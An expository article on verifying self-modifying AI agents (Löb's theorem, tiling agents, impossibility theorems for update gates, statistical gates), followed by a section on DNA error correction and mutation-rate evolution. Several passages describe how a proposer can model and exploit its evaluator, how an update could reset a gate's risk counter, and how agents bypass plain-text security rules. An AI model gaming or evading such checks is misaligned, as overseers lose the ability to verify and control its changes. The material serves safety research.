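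Suppose a parent agent and its planned successor both reason in a formal system T, and the successor is designed to take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. By inspecting the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is in fact safe, the parent also needs the principle that whatever T proves is true, which it does not yet have.

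People who use T may be happy to assume that whatever T proves is true, but T generally cannot prove this. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T can prove "if this statement has a proof in T, it is true" only for statements that T can already prove. Suppose T could prove that if "deleting every file is safe" has a proof in T, then deleting every file is safe. T could then also prove that deleting every file is safe.

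1. A system strong enough for arithmetic can express sentences about its own proofs. One such sentence, L, is "if L has a proof, deleting every file is safe".
2. Suppose L has a proof. T can check that proof, so T can also prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof that deleting every file is safe.
3. By assumption, the claim is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, deleting every file is safe.
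4. Step 3 is the sentence L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 3, deleting every file is safe.

T has proved the claim without using any facts about files. If T could prove this principle for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, so a proof in T would be no evidence that a statement is true.

If the successor supplies a particular proof, the parent can still check each line and accept the conclusion. But a parent that had to approve every action in advance would gain little from building a more capable successor. The parent needs to reason about the successor's design without predicting its individual actions, which researchers call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Löb's theorem obstructs this general reasoning about proofs the parent has not seen.

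One way around this is to have each generation reason in a weaker system than its parent. Adding an axiom that T is reliable produces a system that can prove T reliable, and a further axiom produces one that can do the same for that system. A family that starts ten levels above T can approve ten successors but not an eleventh, and its later members cannot prove some things that their ancestors could.

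In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. The first uses an endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next on a condition it can check for any one system but cannot prove for all of them at once. No system in the sequence is weaker than T. However, if T is ordinary arithmetic and the condition concerns standard set theory, agents built this way believe that set theory contradicts itself.

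The second construction adds an unknown whole number, k, to the system. The parent accepts its successor's proofs if k is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation. People outside the system can take k to be as large as they like, so the chain can run for any number of generations. But k has no clear meaning for the agent. These constructions show that the obstacle is not absolute, though neither is a realistic way for an agent to reason.

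More recent work uses expected value instead of certainty. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed research note, examines an agent that makes some error in judging its successor's future choices. The error carries over to the final result without growing. This result does not guarantee that the agent will approve successors like itself, and the error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

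The obstacle matters less if the proof checker is outside the part of the system that can be edited. Each update can then come with a proof that the checker verifies line by line. The current version does not have to rely on the next one's reasoning, because later updates must pass the same checker. The designers still have to trust the checker's axioms, and the loop cannot replace the checker with a better one.

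### Sound gates and complete gates

Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic gate could separate real improvements from other updates. They treat agents as programs and assume that the gate always reaches a decision. The true score can be something no computer could calculate.

A gate is sound if it accepts only updates that raise the true score, and complete if it accepts every update that does. A gate can be sound simply by rejecting every update, or complete simply by accepting every update, but Moser and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that no gate can be both for all possible programs.

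In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate would accept it and 1 if the gate would reject it.

| Gate's decision | Candidate's output | Candidate's true score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
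| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate has accepted an update that is no improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete |

Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code in this way. The candidate always finishes because the gate does. The construction also works for more realistic scores, such as success on a benchmark or expected reward. It requires only that the score depend on what a program does, and that one possible behaviour receive a higher score than another.

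Moser and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are classical. Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what programs do for every program. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. This candidate is an extreme form of a practical problem, in which a proposer learns to predict its evaluator and exploits the prediction.

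Theorem 2 shows that no gate can return an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This requirement is weaker than deciding correctly on every candidate, because the gate needs to find only one improvement.

Suppose the list begins with a special candidate and continues with endless copies of the current agent, none of which is an improvement. The special candidate runs the search procedure, then outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the procedure picks the special candidate, it has picked a program that scores 0. If the procedure picks a copy or reports finding nothing, the special candidate scores 1 and was the improvement the procedure should have returned.

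### Random, hidden and stateful gates

Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help. Proposition 1 also rules out a gate that tosses coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of error on any update, whether by accepting a non-improvement or by rejecting an improvement. Every sequence of tosses must lead to a decision, so another program could calculate the exact chance of acceptance by working through all the sequences. If the gate tosses three coins and accepts in six of the eight possible sequences, that chance is 75%.

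The other program could then accept every update that the randomised gate has at least a 50% chance of accepting, and reject the rest. Real improvements have at least a two-thirds chance and other updates at most one-third, so the program would be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes the defeating candidate harder to construct. The candidate still exists, so the gate cannot be sound and complete for all programs, but a proposer may never find that candidate. This protection can weaken over time, because a proposer that learns which updates passed can build a model of the gate. A reviewer's comments or scores would help it do so faster.

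A stateful gate, which changes as it makes decisions, has the same weakness, because Theorem 1 applies to the gate in whatever state it is in when it judges an update. The candidate that defeats the gate may differ from state to state, but there is always one. The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, not gates that consult a person.

### What fixed budgets restore

The candidate in Theorem 1 needs enough time to run the gate. Theorem 3 rules this out by limiting how long each test may run, how many proposals the procedure considers and how long it may spend generating each one. The procedure tests the current agent, then each proposal in turn, and returns the first with a higher bounded score. It therefore always finishes, accepts only proposals that raise that score, and finds one if there is one within the budget.

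If each test can last 1,000 steps and there are 50 proposals, testing them all could take 50,000 steps. A candidate that tries to run the whole search inside itself reaches its 1,000-step limit before the search ends, and scores 0. The limits can differ between agents, but the procedure must be able to calculate them in advance.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score. The example of the timed agent showed that a gate can measure that score perfectly and still accept a series of updates that each lower the true score. Fixed budgets solve the problem of self-reference, but they don't make the bounded score a better proxy for the true score.

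Exact testing can also take too much computation to be practical. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to agents that interact with an environment, provided that there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the probabilities are computable fractions, and the number of steps and the agent's computing time are limited. The procedure calculates the expected score over every possible history. If there are 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories. Practical gates test a sample instead, so they can make mistakes by chance.

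### Sound gates that miss some improvements

Theorems 1 and 2 are worst-case results. Every gate fails on some candidate or list, but a real loop might never propose one that makes its gate fail. The theorems rule out a gate that is both sound and complete for all programs. They do not show that self-improvement is impossible or that gates are useless, since a designer can keep soundness by giving up completeness.

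The Gödel machine takes this approach, as does any gate that requires a proof in a reliable formal system. According to Moser and colleagues, such a gate always misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every update the gate would accept by working through all possible proofs. No computer could list every real improvement, because some of them replace an agent that runs for ever, and no general method can confirm this for every such agent. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted updates would produce a complete list of real improvements, which no computer can generate.

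It may be acceptable for a gate to miss some improvements, especially since a governing constraint often needs to establish much less than that an update is an improvement. Suppose agents can reach the network only through one particular instruction. A gate that rejects every update whose code contains that instruction would never accept an update that sends data over the network. It would also reject some harmless updates, including those that contain the instruction but never run it.

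Moser and colleagues suggest restricting the language in which the system writes its updates, but leave open which restrictions would restore which guarantees. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of agents that edit their own harnesses, still lists verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as an open research direction. It recommends combining limits on permitted changes with automatic tests and formal controls on authority and budgets, because during long tasks agents can easily bypass security rules written in plain text.

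### How small errors accumulate

Most working gates rely on test results. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed language model edits its own harness, and pass rates improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Self-Harness* acceptance rule, under which an edit must raise the total score on at least one of the development and held-out task sets without lowering it on the other.

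This is a sensible check, but an edit can pass it by chance. If an edit has no real effect and random variation moves each score up or down independently, both scores will rise, and the gate will accept the edit, about a quarter of the time. More tests would help the gate reject harmful edits, but an edit with no effect would still be as likely to finish slightly ahead as slightly behind. To exclude such edits reliably, the gate has to require improvement by some margin.

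Even a strict gate makes mistakes if it runs for long enough. Suppose it has a 1% chance of accepting each update that is not an improvement, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no mistake in n such updates is 0.99ⁿ.

| Non-improving updates tested | Chance of at least one wrong acceptance | Expected number of wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
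| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

Real errors may not be independent. A flaw in the tests could have no effect for hundreds of updates, then let through every update that exploits it.

This accumulation is one reason some people favour formal proof. Participants in online discussions of tiling agents have argued that ordinary human reasoning could not give enough confidence in a billion self-modifications. Keeping the total risk below 1% over that many changes would require an average risk per change of about one in 100 billion.

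### A shrinking allowance for error

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and set a limit, δ, on the risk over the whole run. One of their schedules allows the test of update i an error chance of

αᵢ = 6δ / (π²i²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allowances add up to exactly δ even if the loop never ends. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. If δ is 5%, the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most 5%. Rejected updates also use up their allowances, because each of their tests could have produced an error.

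A smaller allowance requires more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues show that the gate has enough comparisons if their number, n, exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Each comparison runs the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen task. The true gain is μ, the allowance is α, and the designers will tolerate a chance β of missing a real improvement. The table uses δ = 5% and β = 10%.

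| Update tested | Allowance | Comparisons for a gain of 5 percentage points | Comparisons for a gain of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9,200 | 229,000 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 15,200 | 381,000 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 20,700 | 516,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 25,800 | 645,000 |

The allowance for update 1,000 is a million times smaller than the first, but the test is only 2.8 times as long. With a gain of 5 points each time, 1,000 updates would take about 24 million comparisons, against 11 million for a gate with a constant 1% allowance. A gain one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many comparisons. A loop that has already made its easy improvements would therefore need longer tests both because its allowance is smaller and because its gains are smaller.

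If the designers instead limit the number of comparisons in each test, the gate misses more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a gain of 0.10, with each comparison scored +1 or −1 and a limit of 512 comparisons. With a constant 5% allowance, their test accepted the improvement 29% of the time. When the allowance shrank on a similar schedule, the acceptance rate fell to 4.6% at the tenth test and 1.0% at the fortieth. These rates were low partly because of the particular test they used, but even the best possible test would have accepted the improvement only 14.6% of the time at the tenth test and 4.0% at the fortieth.

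They also prove that a loop with a finite total allowance eventually stops accepting updates if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one test can favour a real improvement. The result doesn't usefully predict when this will happen, because with 512 comparisons per test, their upper bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² × δ, far more than any loop could make. Collecting more evidence in later tests may avoid the limit.

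### Looking at results early

Developers often want to stop a test once the result looks clear. With an ordinary fixed-length test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result would raise the error rate above the allowed level. Wu and colleagues' main procedure avoids this by using a method based on betting.

The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, for example, 20% of it on the new version in each comparison. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a draw leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the stake after every comparison and accept the update as soon as it reaches 1/α.

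For an allowance of 5%, the target is 20, which takes at least 17 wins to reach. For the tenth update in the table above, the target is about 3,290, which takes at least 45 wins, and losses make the test longer in both cases.

### Evidence on statistical gates

Wu and colleagues tested their statistical gate on a program that chose settings for numerical integration, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A quick screen on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate accepted none and reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick screen, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A gate with a constant 5% allowance also made no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical gate. When the researchers required greater numerical accuracy, the quick screen made no errors either, so the extra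 testing brought no benefit.

A second experiment simulated a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful updates. The gate with a constant allowance made an error in 3% to 4% of runs, and the gate with a shrinking allowance did so in 0.2% or less. Almost all of the errors prevented by the shrinking allowance were acceptances of useless updates, not harmful ones. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the gate with the shrinking allowance accepted an average of 0.3 helpful updates per run, compared with 1.3 for the gate with the constant allowance, and achieved about a quarter of the total improvement.

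That would be a poor trade in a loop where useless updates do no damage. It could be worthwhile if a single bad update might cause lasting harm, but this gate tests for average improvement and does not limit rare disasters.

The researchers also ran the procedure on an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points across 25,000 confirmation comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second seemed 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on confirmation, and the gate rejected it. This shows the procedure can run on a learning system, though two decisions are too few to establish its long-run error rate.

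### Protecting what already works

An agent can improve on the tasks that prompted an update but get worse at others. Cai and colleagues therefore use a rule with two separate tests, which requires a sufficient gain on tasks the agent currently fails and limits the average change on tasks it currently completes.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 5 percentage points on the other 60%. If that change were entirely for the worse, the agent would lose 0.6 × 5 = 3 points overall. An update that raises success on the failed tasks by 10 points adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The total gain is therefore at least 1 point, before allowing for measurement error.

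These guaranteed gains add up over successive updates, subject to a limit on the total chance of error, but the rule also caps how far the agent can improve. As the agent improves, it has fewer failures to correct, while the possible loss on the tasks it already completes grows. With the same 5-point limit and a total measurement error of 2 points, the rule cannot approve any further update, even a harmless one, once the agent completes about 93% of its tasks.

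Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve improvements above this ceiling. Improving further near a perfect score may still take more and more testing, because the remaining gains get smaller.

### When the loop produces its own tests

A statistical guarantee applies only to one score and one source of tasks. In Wu and colleagues' method, the gate must fix the candidate before drawing its confirmation tasks. It can draw repeatedly from the same pool if each draw is random and the proposer cannot predict it, but the guarantee then applies only to that pool.

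Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-improving agent may produce its own training data, evaluator and components, but most of the relevant theorems assume that these come from outside. If that assumption fails, the theorems no longer guarantee safe improvement, though the agent may still improve safely. Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture that the guarantees survive when the agent produces these things itself.

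Sengupta's own system keeps its language model frozen and changes only the harness and a small component that steers the model. On 52 SWE-bench problems, the number solved rose from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. Sengupta left the statistical gate on harness edits out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so these results provide no direct evidence for it.

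Wu and colleagues' test compares versions by their current performance, whereas the original Gödel machine compares entire futures. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. A gate could therefore measure every rise in the score correctly and still reject the version whose descendants would have improved the most.

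Like Tan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator out of reach of updates. Their guarantee also depends on protecting access to the confirmation data, the test and the record of how much allowance the gate has used. If an update could reset the count from 1,000 to 1, the next allowance would be a million times larger and the limit on total risk would no longer hold. Any change to these protected parts must be justified separately, because a certificate issued under the old rule cannot authorise a new rule. Pu and colleagues similarly point out that changing an improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier verification results.

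## What rising mutation does to error correction in evolution

Wu and colleagues place their evaluator beyond the reach of change, which living cells can't do with their error correction. A cell makes the proteins that check its DNA by following instructions in that same DNA, so a copying mistake can damage the machinery that catches copying mistakes. Error correction is therefore a constraint inside the editable part of the system. It has worked well enough to sustain life for billions of years, though biologists have also watched it fail.

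### How a cell checks its copies

When the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* divides, an enzyme called DNA polymerase copies its genome of about 5 million letters by building a new strand along each of the two old ones. The mutation rate is the number of copying errors per site per replication. Sniegowski (2017) gives rough rates for each stage of copying, and the last column applies them to a genome of this size.

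| Stage | Errors per letter | Errors per genome |
|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 |
| After repair | 1 in 1 billion | 0.005 |

Proofreading happens while the polymerase is working. If the polymerase inserts a wrong letter, one of its subunits cuts the last few letters off the new strand and the polymerase tries again. *The Symmetrical Wave Pattern of Base-Pair Substitution Rates* puts the benefit of proofreading at about 4,000-fold in *E. coli*, well above the 100-fold in the table.

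Mismatch repair corrects errors that proofreading misses. A protein called MutS finds places where the two DNA strands don't match, but a mismatch alone does not show which strand is wrong. *E. coli* adds a chemical mark to certain sites a few minutes after copying, so until then the unmarked strand must be the new one. MutL coordinates the repair, and MutH cuts the unmarked strand so that other enzymes can replace the faulty stretch. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate* reports that this system repairs more than 99% of the errors it encounters, which lowers the mutation rate about 150-fold.

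Like a governor, mismatch repair compares an output with a reference and corrects the difference. Its reference is the parent DNA strand, so it preserves whatever that strand contains, including old mistakes. It also has to correct a new error before the cell copies its DNA again. Otherwise, one daughter cell inherits two matching strands that both carry the mistake, and the repair system has no mismatch to detect.

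Losing mismatch repair raises the mutation rate of *E. coli* about 100-fold, and losing proofreading raises it 1,000- to 10,000-fold, according to *Mutators Enhance Adaptive Micro-Evolution in Pathogenic Microbes*. The paper describes the loss of proofreading as lethal because mutations would damage too many essential genes at each division.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error a genome can bear before selection stops preserving it. Suppose one sequence copies itself σ times as fast as all of its mutants. Its genome has L sites, and each has a probability u of a copying error. The chance of a perfect copy is

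(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−Lu)

In the time a mutant takes to make one copy, the best sequence makes σ copies, of which σe^(−Lu) are perfect. It can hold its place only if this number is above 1. Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

Lu < ln σ

If a sequence has L = 10,000 sites and the best version reproduces σ = 10 times as fast as the others, the best version persists only when the mutation rate per site, u, is below (ln σ)/L, or about 0.00023. Its share of the population then settles at (σe^(−Lu) − 1)/(σ − 1).

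| Error rate per site | Average errors per copy | Perfect copies | Final share of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.5 | 61% | 56% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 30% |
| 0.0002 | 2 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.00025 | 2.5 | 8% | 0 |

Raising the advantage σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the permitted error rate, while making the genome ten times as long cuts it to a tenth. Sniegowski gives the threshold more simply as u = 1/L, which is the same formula with σ at about 2.7.

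The model assumes a single best sequence and treats every mutant as equally bad, but real genomes contain many sites where a change does no harm. Suppose sequence A copies itself 10 times as fast as its harmful mutants and sequence B only 6 times as fast, but half of B's mutations are harmless. With an average of 0.5 errors per copy, A makes 6.1 copies free of harmful mutations for every 4.7 that B makes. With an average of 2 errors, A makes 1.4 for every 2.2 that B makes. A higher mutation rate can therefore cause a slower type that tolerates mutations better to replace a faster one, without any general collapse, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest".

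Eigen's population is also infinite, so it cannot die out. Sniegowski notes that this makes the threshold's significance for extinction controversial. Past the threshold, the best sequence disappears among its mutants, but they may still be able to reproduce well. *Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses* (Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke, 2007) gives a separate condition for killing a virus: each type must produce, on average, fewer than one descendant that infects a new cell. If the best type infects 1,000 new cells and its mutants infect 100 each, enough mutation would eliminate the best type while the infection kept spreading.

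Small populations can also decline at mutation rates below Eigen's threshold. In organisms that reproduce without exchanging genes, chance sometimes removes the whole fittest group, and the rest cannot easily recreate it. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* describes how repeated losses of this kind, known as Muller's ratchet, can lead to extinction.

### Raising the mutation rate with drugs

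Viruses that store their genes in RNA make about one mistake per 1,000 to 100,000 letters copied, far more than *E. coli*. If that is already close to the most they can tolerate, a drug that adds a few more mistakes might destroy them. Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*, tested this idea with ribavirin, an antiviral drug that viruses build into their genomes in place of a normal letter. *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice* explains that ribavirin weakens a viral population over several rounds of copying as harmful mutations build up. In *Favipiravir elicits antiviral mutagenesis during virus replication in vivo*, the drug favipiravir reduced the amount of norovirus, an RNA virus, in infected mice, sometimes until the researchers could detect no infectious virus. The virus from treated mice had more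 mutations and was less infectious.

These results support lethal mutagenesis, the killing of a virus by raising its mutation rate, but they do not confirm Eigen's formula, since a virus can die out under Bull and colleagues' condition instead. Ribavirin may also work in other ways. *Replicative Homeostasis III*, a hypothesis paper, argues that ribavirin should work well alone against hepatitis C if added mutations explained its effect, and it doesn't. It also objects that the usual models let defective genomes keep copying themselves, when about 40% of single random mutations kill an RNA virus.

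Viruses can also evolve resistance to drugs that raise their mutation rate. virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* describes a poliovirus that resists ribavirin through one change in its copying enzyme, which makes fewer mistakes even without the drug. However, the resistant virus is less fit and less virulent in mice, possibly because more accurate copying produces too little variety to cope with their defences. *A Multi-Step Process of Viral Adaptation to a Mutagenic Nucleoside Analogue* describes another virus that escaped extinction in several steps by changing the kinds of error it made.

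### How bacteria lose their repair systems

The drugs raise the mutation rate from outside. In bacteria, the mechanism that limits mutation can itself fail. Selection, which Wallace compared to a governor, can then spread that failure through the population.

The best evidence comes from Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which follows 12 populations of *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. By 50,000 generations, six of the 12 had become hypermutators, with mutation rates typically about 100 times higher than the ancestor's. The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* traces the increase to mutations in genes that repair DNA or remove molecules that damage it.

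The ancestor makes about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation. A hypermutator makes about 0.05, so about 95% of its offspring still have no new mutation, and harmful mutations reduce its fitness by only about 1%. That loss is enough to eliminate most hypermutators, but new ones keep appearing because breaking any of a dozen or so large genes can create one. The balance between elimination and new mutation keeps hypermutators at perhaps 0.05% of a population.

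A hypermutator spreads when it happens to produce the next big improvement. Each one is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to do so, and as a group they have about a 5% chance of producing the next winner. Bacteria in the experiment do not exchange genes, so the winner's descendants inherit both the improvement and the broken repair system, which biologists call hitchhiking. After 14 such sweeps, the chance that at least one winner was a hypermutator is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The change is then difficult to reverse, because once hypermutators make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that they will produce the next winner too.

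Error correction can improve again when fewer beneficial mutations remain available. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2012) compared genomes from one LTEE population and estimated mutation rates from mutations that do not alter proteins. A fault in the gene mutT had raised the rate about 150-fold. Faults in another gene, mutY, later lowered it by about 40% to 60% in two separate lineages. Wielgoss and colleagues conclude that the lower rate became an advantage as the potential for further adaptation declined.

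The reduction cut the fitness loss from about 1% to 0.5% but left the bacteria highly mutable. A cell that returned to the ancestral mutation rate would have avoided the remaining loss, but a cell at half the hypermutator rate would have produced 50 times as many beneficial mutations as one at the ancestral rate. Selection can therefore favour a series of partial repairs over a complete one.

Bacteria can evolve a lower mutation rate without repairing the gene whose failure raised it. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* followed bacteria with a piece missing from their MutS gene for 1,500 generations. Some descendants had mutation rates more than 35 times lower, although the gene was still broken. The paper suggests that these bacteria may have evolved to produce less of the reactive oxygen that damages DNA, with the lower mutation rate as a side effect.

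A high mutation rate can also persist while doing little harm. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) found *E. coli* with mutation rates up to 1,000 times normal in the guts of mice. A fault in proofreading caused the high rates, and the cells survived it because a further mutation in the polymerase stabilised their fitness. Lineages with very different rates coexisted for more than 1,000 generations, and some accumulated over 600 mutations. Most of the harmful mutations must each have reduced fitness by at most about 0.01% per generation.

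### When the rate keeps rising

A broken repair gene usually causes one large jump in the mutation rate. *Complete genetic linkage can subvert natural selection* (Gerrish, Colato and colleagues, 2007) sets out a theory in which the rate can keep rising until the population dies out. If genes that affect the mutation rate are always inherited with the genes around them, each new beneficial mutation can bring a higher mutation rate with it. The University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* explains why the rate falls less readily than it rises. A lineage with a higher mutation rate benefits as soon as it gains a beneficial mutation, while a lineage with better repair benefits slowly, as its burden of harmful mutations declines.

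There is some evidence that mutation rates can rise repeatedly. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* describes an earlier antibiotic experiment with *E. coli* whose mutation rate was already high because one gene was disabled. Mutations in other genes repeatedly raised the rate further.

In *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017) began with an even more extreme strain, with defects in both proofreading and mismatch repair and a mutation rate up to 4,500 times normal. They divided it into 40 populations and restarted each one daily from a single random cell for 50 days, or about 1,250 generations. This weakened selection so much that mutations that reduced fitness by less than about 8% could accumulate freely.

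Eleven populations died out, and mutation rates had risen in all of those that Singh and colleagues could measure using resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin. Among the survivors, rates measured with a second antibiotic had fallen in 7 of 9 populations grown on a sparse medium and 12 of 18 grown on a rich one. The researchers could not tell whether the rises came from hitchhiking or from the steady accumulation of damage to repair genes. The link with extinction is also a correlation, since they did not control which populations' rates rose or fell.

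Studies of mutation often combine a high mutation rate, which may stay constant, with one that keeps increasing, though the two matter differently for a regulator.

| Work | What happened to the mutation rate | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen's model | Constant | The effect of a high rate |
| Crotty and colleagues | A drug raised it from outside | The effect of a higher rate |
| The LTEE | It jumped in six populations and later fell by about half in one of them | The loss and partial recovery of repair |
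| Singh and colleagues | It began very high, then rose in populations that died out and fell in most survivors | Further change from a high starting point |
| Gerrish and colleagues | It rose repeatedly, in theory | Possible runaway increase |

None of these experiments raised the mutation rate steadily to find out when repair would fail, but Eigen's formula can illustrate the effect. Suppose the error rate per site starts at 0.00001 and doubles every ten generations, with L = 10,000 and σ = 10 as before. It passes the threshold of 0.00023 after about 45 generations. A repair system that removes 99% of the errors delays this until about generation 112. Raising σ to 100 instead would delay it by only ten generations. If the error rate keeps doubling, repair can only delay the failure, as with the regulator facing a growing disturbance.

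### How good repair can become

Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis explains why populations do not evolve perfect repair. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours better repair. But each further improvement prevents fewer mutations, and eventually the benefit is too small for selection to overcome genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is.

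*The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* gives Lynch's estimate that, in species that reproduce sexually, the disadvantage of a gene that raises the mutation rate is roughly the total harm from the extra mutations it causes in one generation. Later mutations matter little, because chromosome shuffling soon separates them from the gene. The same reasoning applies to a gene that improves repair. Suppose each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.1%, and a gene halves the number of such mutations. As a rule of thumb, selection can act on the gene only if its advantage exceeds 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ, the effective population size, measures how strongly chance affects the population.

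| Harmful mutations per generation before the change | Benefit of halving them | Effective population size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 200,000 |

Larger populations should therefore evolve lower mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms, which have huge populations, than in vertebrates, which have much smaller ones, as the hypothesis predicts. It is less clear whether the hypothesis explains differences among mammals. The human mutation rate is among the highest measured per generation but among the lowest per cell division. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* cites this as evidence that population size is not the only constraint.

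The hypothesis also implies that when one layer of checking improves, faults in the other layers can accumulate, because selection acts on the total error rate and those faults now matter less. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* found that bacteria without mismatch repair quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that the other layers had room to improve. Adding a check may lower the error rate at first, but selection could later allow the older checks to decay.

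### When selection removes useful variation

A regulator can also fail by suppressing too much change. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* compared bacteria evolving at a range of mutation rates. Populations with modestly raised rates adapted faster, while some with the highest rates adapted less well. The best mutation rate for adaptation is intermediate, and selection does not necessarily produce it.

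Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this with Avida, a program in which self-copying programs mutate and compete. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. Programs that evolved the ability to perform logic operations ran faster and so reproduced faster. The researchers first ran populations for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation. The best final results came at a rate of about 4.6.

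They then let each program inherit its own mutation rate, with small random changes. Whether the rates began at 10 or at 0.001, they ended far below the best rate of 4.6, though those that began at 10 passed through it on the way down. On a logarithmic scale where each point is a tenfold increase, fitness averaged 14.5 in populations with a mutation rate fixed at 4.6. In populations whose rates could evolve, fitness averaged 4.6 if the rates began high and 1.2 if they began low.

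Low mutation rates won because they helped sooner. Populations with the lowest fixed rate had the highest fitness before generation 50, and those with a rate of 4.6 took the lead only from about generation 230. When Clune and colleagues made programs with the 4.6 rate compete directly against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs, even though a population that never mutates can never improve.

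The researchers suspected the cause was the shape of the fitness landscape, a surface whose height represents fitness. On a rugged landscape, reaching a higher peak may require first crossing a valley, a series of changes that each lower fitness. The researchers built a simpler version of Avida in which they could set the valley's width. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate. With wide valleys, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell by orders of magnitude.

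A further experiment supported this explanation. Programs with the best mutation rate for a wide valley competed against programs with a quarter of that rate. When both began on the lower peak, the low-mutation programs took over in 24 of 250 runs. When one high-mutation program started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for an improvement, the low-mutation programs never took over. A lower rate also lengthens the wait for the next improvement, which gives still lower rates more time to spread.

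This appears to contradict Gerrish and colleagues' prediction of runaway increases in mutation rate. Clune and colleagues think the prediction assumes a smooth fitness landscape, where improvements are always close by, and that the increase should not occur on rugged landscapes. The hypermutators in the LTEE fit this account reasonably well, since they spread while improvements were still easy to find.

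### Self-adjusting mutation in software

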